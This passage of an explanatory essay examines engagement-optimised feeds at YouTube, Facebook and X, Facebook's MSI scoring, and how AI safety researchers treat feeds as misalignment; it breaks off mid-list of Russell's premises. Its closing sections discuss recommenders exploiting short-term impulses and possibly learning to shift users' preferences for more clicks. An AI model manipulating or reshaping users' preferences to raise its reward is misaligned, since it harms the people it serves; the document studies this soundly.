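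A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), points to replies as one source of the gap. The study recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024, asked them about general values such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts. Participants' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with the values the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

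The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well. Replies matched them much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07), perhaps because people reply to posts they object to. Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that angry replies may therefore teach the algorithm to show people more of what angers them. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on personal engagement included only 961 events from 149 people. Holding a value is also different from wanting to see posts about it. Still, the result fits poorly with the 2021 model, in which a reply was nearly as good a sign of value as a like.

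### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. What people say they prefer may not predict what they do, and they may tell a researcher what they think the researcher wants to hear. Ruth watched the tool clips for more than half an hour, while giving the documentary five stars took her one tap. Someone who wants to seem cultured can easily rate a film about the Aral Sea highly, but few people would sit through dozens of such films just to seem cultured. Surveys also miss most users, and the few who answer may not be typical.

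The Twitter audit is open to the same doubts. Participants knew that researchers would read their answers, and some may have said they didn't want angry political tweets because that seemed respectable. Judging twenty tweets one by one is also unlike scrolling past them. But people trying mainly to look virtuous would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as on their own side, and the feed built from their answers kept the attacks on their opponents.

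People spent more time on the engagement feed and also said they liked it slightly better overall (by 0.06), which gives some support to those who defend behaviour as a guide to what people want. The case against the feed therefore rests mostly on political tweets and on how it made people feel about one another.

The argument that people show their preferences by what they give up is weaker than it looks, though. The time Ruth spent shows that something kept her watching, but in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the lost time is what harms her. Giving something up is good evidence of a preference when the person has weighed the loss, and the model's impulsive self never does. Milli and colleagues would keep using behaviour but give people's stated preferences more influence.

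### Users who try to steer the algorithm

Defenders of behavioural data could also argue that users can correct a bad feed themselves by ignoring what they don't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows when this would be worthwhile. In its model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximise engagement, and it infers the user's type from what she accepts and refuses.

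Suppose tool clips hold Ruth for twenty minutes and documentaries for ten, but she gets a reward of 4 from the clips and 5 from a documentary. If she always accepts both, the algorithm will keep offering clips. It will switch to documentaries only if she accepts clips less than half the time. But each time she refuses a clip, she gives up the reward of 4 she would have got from watching it.

In the harder case, most other users want the clips, so the algorithm offers them by default and Ruth has to refuse outright to show that she is different. Let γ be the weight that she gives to the next step compared with the present one. If she accepts clips for ever, her total reward is 4/(1 − γ). If she refuses once and then gets documentaries for ever, it is 5γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ is above 4/5. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which has to exceed

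(reward from the documentary) / (difference between the two rewards)

Here that is 5/1, so Ruth has to look more than five steps ahead. If the clips were worth 4.5 to her, she would have to look more than ten. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the clips, which is the outcome the algorithm optimizes for.

A button that lets users signal disinterest at little loss to themselves makes this easier. If pressing it lowers Ruth's reward by 0.5, the horizon in the first example falls from 5 steps to 3.5, because she can send the signal without giving up all of the clips. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows their strategies, so the numbers aren't estimates for any real app. But the result is a reason to offer such buttons even if most people rarely press them.

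Shirali also cites empirical evidence that people behave strategically towards recommenders, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. Ruth might skip a clip about tools that she would have enjoyed, because she doesn't want a feed full of them. The log records only that she skipped it, so the next model may learn that she doesn't like tools.

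## What happened when large feeds were optimised for engagement?

YouTube and Facebook have both replaced the metric their feeds maximise because the old one rewarded things the company didn't want, and in both cases the new metric had side effects too. Facebook may look worse partly because much of what is known about its changes comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager turned whistleblower, disclosed in 2021, whereas YouTube's history comes largely from its own announcements.

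### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

When Cristos Goodrow took over search and recommendations at YouTube in early 2011, his team cared most about views. The engineers used a machine-learning system to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. But users often switched quickly between videos instead of finishing long ones, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*.

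In a 2021 account of its recommender, YouTube described a viewer looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. She clicks on a thumbnail that seems to show the match, but the video is of a person in a bedroom talking about it. If she finds the footage on her fifth try, YouTube has logged five views, whereas a better recommender would have led her to it on the first try and logged one.

In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking videos by views to ranking them by watch time. It changed its suggested videos first and its search results a little later, as Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported. In a post that year, YouTube explained that ranking by views had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, for example with cleavage in their thumbnails. It took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. YouTube also gave commercial reasons in the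 post. More viewing meant more revenue for its partners, and it hoped to compete with television, which the average household watched for several hours a day.

Views immediately fell by 20%, but people spent more time watching. The new system favoured videos that led people to watch others, so it wasn't entirely myopic.

### Predicting minutes

To rank by watch time, YouTube needed to estimate how many minutes of viewing each video would bring in per impression (each time YouTube displayed its thumbnail). Ruth's app multiplied two predictions to get this estimate, which was 0.20 minutes for the clip about the rusty vice. In their 2016 paper on YouTube's recommender, Covington and Adams estimated it with a single model, using weighted logistic regression.

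Ordinary logistic regression could predict whether Ruth will click. It adds up weighted features of Ruth and the video to get a number z, and converts z into a probability p with the same logistic function that BPR uses. The odds of a click, p/(1 − p), equal e^z. During training, the loss is −ln p for each impression that led to a click and −ln(1 − p) for each one that didn't.

YouTube's version multiplies the loss on each clicked impression by the number of minutes watched, and leaves the others alone. Suppose the app shows a video N times to people whose features are identical, and k of them click and watch for T₁, T₂, … T_k minutes. The total loss is

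−(T₁ + … + T_k) ln p − (N − k) ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = (T₁ + … + T_k) / (N − k)

Because of the weights, p is no longer the probability of a click, and the odds equal the total minutes watched divided by the number of people who didn't click. Average watch time per impression is the same total divided by N, the number of impressions. The two are close when few people click, which is normal for a thumbnail.

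| Per 1,000 impressions | Rusty vice | Aral Sea documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 50 | 10 |
| Total minutes watched | 200 | 140 |
| True minutes per impression | 0.200 | 0.140 |
| Model's estimate (the odds) | 200/950 = 0.211 | 140/990 = 0.141 |

To rank videos for Ruth, the software only has to compute e^z for each one and sort them by the result. If half of all viewers clicked, this estimate of watch time would be double the true figure. The blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* works through the derivation, which is easy to miss in the original paper.

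This deals with one of BPR's faults. The item about the actors' feud, which Ruth left after twenty seconds, now counts for that time instead of a full click. But the model still gives equal weight to minutes she enjoyed and minutes she regretted.

### YouTube adds satisfaction

By August 2012 some creators had adapted to the new measure by making their videos longer, and YouTube warned them that viewers might leave. In *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?*, Edwin Chen, a former engineer at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, writes that optimising for watch time led to "longer videos for the sake of longer videos" and to clicks on racy thumbnails, which the change was supposed to discourage. Chen was also promoting his company, which sells human ratings of content. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, report that critics inside and outside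 YouTube blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. These are opinions from people who knew the system well, but they don't measure how much watch time changed what people saw.

YouTube accepted part of the criticism, writing in 2021 that not all watch time is equal. The company says it changed its recommender in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, which it judges from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. It also measures "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars. Ruth's half-hour of tool clips would not count, because she gave them two stars.

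Measures of viewer satisfaction can also miss harmful content. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw about Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than thirty times as many likes as dislikes, because the people watching them mostly agreed with them. YouTube similarly says that videos claiming the Earth is flat may leave their viewers very satisfied.

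YouTube responded by overruling its viewers on some subjects. It trains people to assess videos against published guidelines, uses their assessments to train a model, and applies the model to every video on the site. Since 2019, it has demoted videos that the model classifies as borderline, meaning close to breaking the site's rules. YouTube says that, as a result, Americans' viewing of borderline videos recommended from channels they don't subscribe to fell by 70%. With this change, YouTube decided that some things people want to watch are bad for them or for others, whereas the earlier change from clicks to watch time was an attempt to measure more accurately what viewers want.

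YouTube denies that it loses much viewing by doing this. It says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging than others on average, and that total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. If the company's own figures are right, predicted watch time on individual videos had been a poor guide to total watch time, perhaps because such predictions can leave out how a video affects what people watch later.

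### Facebook sets a price on each response

In January 2018 Mosseri, who ran Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would give priority to posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented this as a sacrifice. He said research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends, so he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

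The company also had a motive it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. In the Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found both motives in internal memos and training videos.

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and gave its staff just over a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction should earn. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. So the points partly reflected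 how well a response encouraged people to keep posting, which is different from how much a reader gained from seeing the post.

The launch values were:

- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", or for a reshare with no added text
- 15 points for replying to an event invitation (Hagey and Horwitz give 30)
- 30 points for a "significant" comment, message or reshare, which generally meant one with at least five different words.

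Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The number was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Facebook used MSI to measure success and ranked the feed with a related but more complicated formula. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the Washington Post investigation *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that Facebook's software could use more than 10,000 signals to predict how people would respond to a post. The software then combined many weighted factors, some of them negative, into one score. The core of the calculation is the same kind of weighted sum that ranked videos for Ruth, with points as the weights.

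### Scoring two posts

Suppose Ruth has two friends on Facebook who posted this morning. One has shared a photo of her newly painted canal boat, and the other has written a rant about a parking fine. The model predicts these responses from every hundred people like Ruth:

| Predicted response | Canal boat | Parking fine |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 10 | 3 |
| "Love" reactions | 1 | 0 |
| "Angry" reactions | 0 | 3 |
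| Significant comments | 0.2 | 0.3 |

At the launch values, the boat post scores 10 + (1 × 5) + (0.2 × 30) = 21 and the parking fine rant scores 3 + (3 × 5) + (0.3 × 30) = 27, so Ruth sees the rant first. Facebook later lowered the weights on reactions several times. The next table uses the values that Merrill and Oremus report, keeping likes at 1 and comments at 30.

| Weight on reactions | Canal boat | Parking fine |
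|---|---|---|
| 5 for every reaction (from 2017) | 21 | 27 |
| 4 for every reaction (2018) | 20 | 24 |
| 1.5 for every reaction (2020) | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| 0 for "angry", 2 for "love" (September 2020) | 18 | 12 |

The boat overtakes the parking fine at the third set of weights. (The predictions are invented, and both posts come from friends, so neither score needs a discount for distance.)

Suppose the rant starts an argument, and the predicted number of comments doubles to 0.6. With the angry reaction weighted at zero, the rant scores 3 + 0 + 18 = 21 and ranks first again. The formula still rewards anger even after the angry reaction is removed from it, because angry people also comment.

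### What Facebook's researchers reported

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best. One of them, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with one another about race. MSI could not distinguish these exchanges from the conversations Facebook wanted.

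BuzzFeed had a stake, having lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own staff were finding similar problems. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. Other researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

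Political parties had noticed too. In an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they were trapped in negative campaigning. Parties have an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their own attacks, and the report contains their estimates, not a count of posts. But if they were right, the algorithm had changed what people posted as well as which posts others saw. A test that only reorders existing posts would miss that effect.

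Outsiders saw some of the same pattern. A 2019 report described by Nieman Lab (2021) found that articles on divisive subjects such as abortion and guns had risen after the change, and that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages.

The angry reaction was a strange thing to reward. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that it was much more frequent on low-quality political news, political misinformation and false health claims. Zuckerberg had publicly told a user that people could press it to show that they disliked something, but doing so made the algorithm more likely to show them similar posts.

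Still, angry reactions were a small part of the total. A 2020 document lists 429 million a week, compared with 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At five points per emoji reaction and one per like, the angry reactions would earn about 2 billion points, the loves 55 billion and the likes 63 billion. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Washington Post for writing as though Facebook had singled out anger, when all the new emojis had received the same extra weight. That criticism is fair as a point about intentions, but the harm would come from the minority of posts on which anger was common, many of them about politics or health.

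### Which repairs Facebook made

In 2019, staff proposed giving different reactions different values, but managers dropped the idea more than once. In 2020, after further research showed that people didn't like angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 points and then, in September, cut "angry" to zero. A planning document from that July shows staff asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public.

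Data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook didn't change. This is better evidence about the formula than the complaints from publishers and political parties, because the company changed a weight and measured the effect. It also suggests that Facebook could have made the same change years earlier with little loss of user activity.

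Another fix seemed likely to reduce engagement more. Facebook's algorithm included a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced this term for political and health posts after tests showed that doing so limited false content. An employee named Anna Stepanov then proposed extending the change. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI had started as a proxy for people's well-being, but it had become the reason for rejecting a change meant to protect them. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

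A third kind of repair, which lowered the scores of suspect posts, sometimes failed because the software set no maximum score. Typical scores were in the hundreds, but a few posts scored as high as a billion, and halving such a score would still leave the post at the top of the feed.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that those divisions had been growing for decades. That is probably true, but the company's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the change made discussion on Facebook angrier. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook employed a team to catch them. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI had not been a "sea change", because the feed already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested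 several versions before launch.

### What engagement ranking gains

Companies keep ranking by engagement because people use ranked feeds more. Usage "immediately drops" wherever Facebook turns ranking off, according to "Is Ranking Good?", an internal presentation from 2018 that Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Its author called the evidence for ranking "nearly universal" but also thought ranking had a drawback. If an algorithm hides the posts of dull acquaintances, adding another acquaintance has no downside, so people accumulate friends they don't care about and share less that is personal. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.

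Experiments that compare ranked feeds with chronological ones give an idea of how much ranking increases engagement. In a 2018 test at Facebook, people shown posts in mostly chronological order spent about 3% less time on the site after ten days, and the gap was still widening. Their meaningful social interactions (MSI) fell by about 20%. In a longer experiment that the company ran with academics during the 2020 US election campaign, three months of a chronological feed cut time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

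Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, changes less. Across platforms' experiments, engagement ranking typically raises the number of daily users by 1% to 9% compared with a chronological feed. Executives tend to care more about retention than about clicks or comments, although it takes longer to measure.

Retention is also better evidence of user benefit than time spent is. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions can leave a user worse off, but she stops opening the app if it is bad enough for her overall. A feed that brings more people back each day presumably gives many of them something they value. They could also be returning out of habit, and daily user counts can't distinguish between these reasons.

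MSI itself had mixed results on these measures. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users, while time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But according to a November 2019 research note quoted by Metz, the time people spent looking at their News Feeds rose in 2018. The two results may come from measuring different things. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer made people visit more often, and that ranking public content well was a better strategy.

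### Current objectives and the courts

The platforms now describe their objectives in terms of interest and satisfaction. Meta says on its transparency site that Facebook's feed uses thousands of signals, many of them likes, shares and comments, to predict what each user "will find most interesting". Neither that page nor YouTube's list of signals gives the weight of a comment or a minute of viewing. Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply a weight of up to 27, close to the 30 that Facebook chose for a comment in 2018.

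American courts have begun to consider whether products built to hold people's attention are defective. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in the design and operation of their platforms and had failed to warn users of the risks to minors. The plaintiff, Kaley, who was 20, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said the platforms had contributed to her depression and body dysmorphia. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's child exploitation laws.

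The Los Angeles case was about features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The court told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that this was because US law shields platforms from liability for what their users publish. Her lawyers had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, so the verdict doesn't establish that it was the main cause. The verdict also doesn't establish that ranking by predicted engagement is negligent in itself.

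Meta argued that Kaley's difficulties had other causes, including a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said it is a streaming platform rather than a social media site, and that she had averaged one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. Both companies said they would appeal. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) and Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported.

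## How did news feeds become an example of misalignment for safety researchers?

AI safety researchers had been discussing news feeds for almost ten years by the time a jury heard Kaley's case in 2026. Some cite feeds as evidence that misaligned AI already harms people. Others use them to illustrate how a system goes wrong when it optimises a proxy, or see them as a place to test methods that more powerful AI will need. The claim that feeds do harm requires evidence of their effects on people, but a feed could be a good place to test methods even if it harmed nobody.

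### Christiano's proposal

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an early proposal in *Optimizing the news feed*, a December 2016 post on his blog. He wanted feeds to optimise for users' reflective preferences, meaning what they would want to see if they stopped to think about it. A company would survey users in detail about which posts they wanted, train a model to predict their answers, and rank the feed by the model's predictions.

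The next day, Christiano (2016) described a similar arrangement for online discussions in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*. A trusted moderator judges a limited number of comments, and a model learns to predict how the moderator would judge the rest. Ordinary users can judge comments too, which helps the model predict the moderator's judgments. A feed could use clicks in the same way. The app would use Ruth's nine tool clips to help predict how she would rate such clips the next morning, and it would optimise for that rating.

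Facebook was already doing some of this by hand. *The rise of human centred data science at Facebook* (Carrigan, 2016) quotes a press account of the company's "feed quality panel". From summer 2014, Facebook paid several hundred people in Knoxville to come to an office every day and comment on their own feeds. They wrote a short paragraph about each story and told the company what they would rather have seen. Christiano said his idea was in some sense a formal version of what Facebook did when it surveyed users and adjusted the ranking in response.

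His post drew 13 comments on LessWrong (2016), a forum popular with AI safety researchers. In that discussion, Christiano thought there was a more than 50% chance that within five years Google or Facebook would have a service that surveyed users in detail about what to display and explicitly optimised for their answers. He argued that machine learning was becoming more useful, that the public increasingly wanted companies to optimise responsibly, and that a company that ignored this would damage its image with customers and especially with the people it hoped to hire. In the long run, he expected services like Facebook to maximise total welfare and take a share of it as payment.

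One commenter replied that economics has many models, such as the standard model of monopoly, in which markets don't maximise welfare. They also pointed out that Facebook checked every change to the feed against engagement, time spent and advertising revenue. Facebook must have expected users' complaints for years, so its past conduct was the best guide to what it would do next.

### How the forecast turned out

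The five years in Christiano's prediction ended in December 2021, and on a generous reading he was right. By then YouTube was using viewer surveys to measure "valued watchtime", and Facebook had announced that it would rank posts by "qualitative feedback" as well as engagement, according to Digiday's *‘Showing people what they want’*. Fortune (2017) reported that Facebook distinguished between each user's behavioural self, seen in what they click and share, and their aspirational self, seen in what they ask for in surveys but don't click on.

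On a stricter reading, the service would have to make people's considered answers its main objective, and Facebook did not. In an engineering post eleven months before the deadline, Facebook (2021) described ranking the feed by a score that combines all the software's predictions about a post. In such a score, a predicted survey answer is weighed against predicted comments and shares. Zuckerberg was also unwilling to sacrifice MSI to limit false content, much as the sceptical commenter might have expected.

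Christiano also expected Facebook and similar products to move gradually in his direction over the coming decade, and wrote that it would probably be a bad sign if they didn't. Near the end of that decade, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by a group of experts on recommenders, still found that some platforms maximise predicted engagement in ways that can put clicks and likes ahead of stronger signals of long-term value to users.

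Christiano was lead author of the 2017 paper on training AI systems with people's comparisons of their behaviour. He had both ideas within months of each other, but that doesn't show that one led to the other.

### Can a model predict slow judgments?

Christiano's plan would work only if a model could predict considered judgments after seeing fairly few of them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) set out to test this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. In their example, a student is looking for lectures on YouTube. Clicks and likes mostly record quick impressions, but the student would prefer recommendations from someone who had checked the lecture's facts. If checking one lecture takes five hours, nobody can collect millions of such judgments. Quick reactions take almost no effort to collect, so the researchers hoped to combine many of them with a few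 slow judgments.

They also had AI safety in mind. One way to keep a very capable system aligned is to have it make each decision as a human would, but this is only promising if it imitates careful decisions rather than snap ones.

Volunteers gave probabilities for two kinds of statement. Some were estimation puzzles, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. People had 15 seconds for a first answer, another minute to revise it, and three more minutes to revise it again. The others were claims by politicians and journalists, which people could research online for up to eight minutes in all. The researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people.

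The data was poor for the purpose. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than expected. Differences between people were also hard to distinguish from noise, so the models couldn't learn from similar users as a recommender does. That may be partly because the typical volunteer answered only about five questions of each kind. Evans and colleagues concluded that they needed a better dataset, which leaves open whether the approach could work.

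### The case for working on recommenders

In May 2019, Ivan Vendrov and Nixon posted *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. They made a broader case, arguing mainly that work on recommenders would help researchers align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can.

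Safety researchers saw several technical problems that recommenders share with the other AI systems they study. Both have to withstand manipulation, and intelligence agencies and companies constantly attack real recommenders with far more resources than an in-house testing team has. Both also have to use scarce human feedback well, for example by choosing which items to ask people about. Both should be able to explain their choices and understand goals that people state in ordinary language, such as "spend more time with friends".

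Safety researchers often tested such methods in gridworlds, toy environments made of squares. A recommender has millions of real users with complicated wishes, so testing methods there could show researchers sooner which ones work. In one proposal, the app would send Ruth a monthly summary of how she had divided her time. She would say how she'd like to divide it, and the app would adjust its recommendations to match.

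Vendrov and Nixon thought companies had not built aligned recommender systems because the research was too risky for any one of them to fund. They expected companies to invest once someone showed that such a system was practical and profitable. Their median estimate was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years could make this happen three years sooner.

They also estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human life every year. If aligned recommendations made that time 1% better, the gain by their reckoning would be a million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to a year in full health.

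They guessed that solving the recommender problem would solve 1% to 10% of AGI alignment and reduce the risk from AI by 0.01% to 0.1%. They valued the whole risk at 3 billion QALYs a year, so the reduction would be worth 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, roughly as much as the direct benefit. It isn't clear why solving 1% of the problem should remove only 0.01% of the risk, but they seem to have multiplied by a separate estimate that doubling spending on AI safety would cut the risk by 1%. Vendrov admitted to "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

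The post also describes how success could backfire. People who grow used to helpful, transparent recommenders might trust AI too much and hand decisions to more capable systems on which the same methods fail. Vendrov and Nixon called this false confidence. The methods could also have a dual use, since a company could use them to increase the anger in a feed as well as to reduce it. And a partly aligned feed might suppress justified anger, such as anger at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

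### Shah's objections

Vendrov and Nixon opened by saying that recommenders were extremely addictive and contributed to damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, looked at the four sources they linked to. Two were news articles, which he ignored on principle. The third was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and if anything it described people using Facebook to maintain relationships. The fourth did report that phones reduce cognitive capacity, but Shah asked why recommenders should be blamed when the cause could just as easily be email. He was unsure whether there was a major problem.

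Shah argued that nobody can be confident a change to a feed will do more good than harm unless someone has identified a specific problem. He also saw no reason to expect altruists to do better than the companies' own staff, unless they could show where a company's incentives led it to do damage. He thought people whose real concern was AGI should do whatever helped most with AGI, and he doubted that would be work on recommenders.

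One author agreed that the evidence of harm was "quite weak and speculative", and in October 2021 the authors added a note to the post saying so. They kept their conclusion because their main argument was about the benefit to AGI alignment. But the concession weakens their estimate of the direct benefit, since they had given no source for the 1%.

The author who replied to Shah still thought some changes would be good even if feeds had caused no harm, such as optimising for what users endorse when they look back. Shah answered with ways this could fail. If a company trained a reward model on as many considered judgments as it could afford, then used it to train the recommender, the reward model might give high scores to terrible things that its training data didn't cover. In Shah's example, the reward model has learned that encouraging people to do what they want is good, so the recommender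 promotes posts that encourage suicide.

The people who supply the judgments might also differ from other users. Or they might judge badly, rejecting everything that seems unvirtuous until the feed is so dull that people leave. Ruth gave the tool clips two stars, but she might miss them if they disappeared.

They also disagreed about whether a recommender resembles AGI closely enough to be useful. Shah had written elsewhere that alignment is fundamentally about systems that act deliberately. The author replied that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning can already carry out new sequences of actions towards an objective in a changing world. Shah thought most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked before. If he is right, a method that works on a feed could fail on an AI that makes plans.

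Another commenter thought the problem was political, because the algorithms already did what their makers intended, which was to maximise engagement. Such a feed is misaligned only with its users, not its owner. This doesn't fully describe Facebook's experience with MSI, since the company hadn't wanted people arguing under BuzzFeed links.

### Measuring alignment

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender commented on the post that they didn't know what it meant to ask why recommenders weren't aligned. The engineer argued that Netflix's system was already aligned in a basic sense, because people would certainly prefer its recommendations to random ones. Without a way to measure alignment, the engineer couldn't tell whether Netflix was making progress.

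Someone replied that even the basic standard might not be met. This commenter had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the commenter wanted, and suggested counting a recommender as aligned if its users are better off because it exists. But that is also hard to measure. In a later comment, someone asked whether, if Netflix followed people's stated preferences and more of them cancelled, that would mean they truly preferred not to have Netflix.

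Vendrov and Nixon co-wrote the 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues, though their employer had kept their names off earlier versions. Their 2019 post had proposed recommenders as a way to make progress on AGI, whereas the 2021 paper applied ideas from alignment research to recommenders.

Companies already have a way to correct problems in their recommenders. Staff notice a problem, such as clickbait, and name it. People label examples of it, engineers train a model on the labels, and the recommender shows less of whatever the model detects. Companies first tried simple measures of clickbait, such as how long readers stay on a page before coming back, but models trained on labelled examples worked better.

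Stray and colleagues mainly criticize this process for being reactive. Each round can take months or years and often begins only after a problem is widespread. A repair may also cause a new problem that is harder to measure, perhaps replacing clickbait with addiction. The designers are also most likely to notice the problems that affect them and their friends.

They suggested four improvements. The one that most directly answered the engineer's question was to borrow measures of well-being from public policy, which combine people's reports of how they feel with facts about their lives. Partnership on AI, where Stray worked, has cautioned that optimising only for survey answers is likely to fail in predictable ways, so these measures would need to be combined with other research.

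A second suggestion was to involve the people a system affects. In one project, volunteer drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a food delivery service each helped build a model of their own views. An algorithm then counted each model's output as a vote on who should get deliveries. The participants saw this algorithm as fairer, and it distributed food better.

The paper also proposed that recommenders learn values through continuing interaction with users. One candidate method was inverse reward design, which treats the objective an engineer writes down as evidence of what she wanted, not as the final goal. If Ruth's app treated watch time this way, it could account for the chance that its designers hadn't meant to reward the ninth tool clip.

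The last suggestion, which was close to Christiano's, was that a company could show users a summary of the past month, give them time to think about it, and ask how well it matched their goals. Stray and colleagues didn't test any of this on a large platform, and Shah's worries about considered judgments apply to it too.

### Feeds as a warning

A 2022 lecture on alignment at Princeton University also used feeds as evidence of harm. The slides include the question of whether misalignment is already causing serious harm, followed by the claim that 64% of people who joined extremist Facebook groups did so because of Facebook's algorithms. If this figure counts everyone who joined a group after Facebook suggested it, it includes people who would have found the group anyway and so overstates the algorithms' effect.

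The evidence that engagement is a faulty proxy is stronger than the evidence that feeds change people's politics. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by engagement* that the posts with the highest predicted engagement are very often clickbait, scams or misinformation, because engagement measures only immediate appeal. This is enough to illustrate how optimizing a proxy can go wrong, whether or not feeds have any political effect.

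AI companies now use the example mainly in this way. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called social media feeds an example of misaligned AI, saying that they understand people's short-term preferences well and exploit them at the expense of long-term ones. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic warns that apps optimised for engagement can fail their users' long-term interests and says that Claude should be different. Both companies sell chatbots and have reason to distance them from social media, so these passages are better evidence of what the companies say they want than of how their products behave.

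Altman's feed exploits preferences that people already have. In a comment on Christiano's 2016 post, a former Facebook employee had raised a different worry, that optimising for clicks also changes the user. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a recommender could learn to change users because doing so earns it more clicks.

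## Can a recommender learn to change what its users want?

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book about controlling AI, Russell argues that software can get more clicks by changing people's preferences than by showing them what they already like. Once their preferences are more predictable, the software can keep showing them items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the software could get more clicks by making users more extreme. He thinks the consequences already include a resurgence of fascism and could include the end of the European Union and NATO.

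Russell is claiming both that a recommender could learn to do this and that recommenders have done it. Even the claim that they could rests on four premises:

1. Showing people items changes what they want.
2. Some of these changes raise the reward, such as clicks, that the system collects later.
3. The training method gives a recommendation credit for later reward as well as for the next click.
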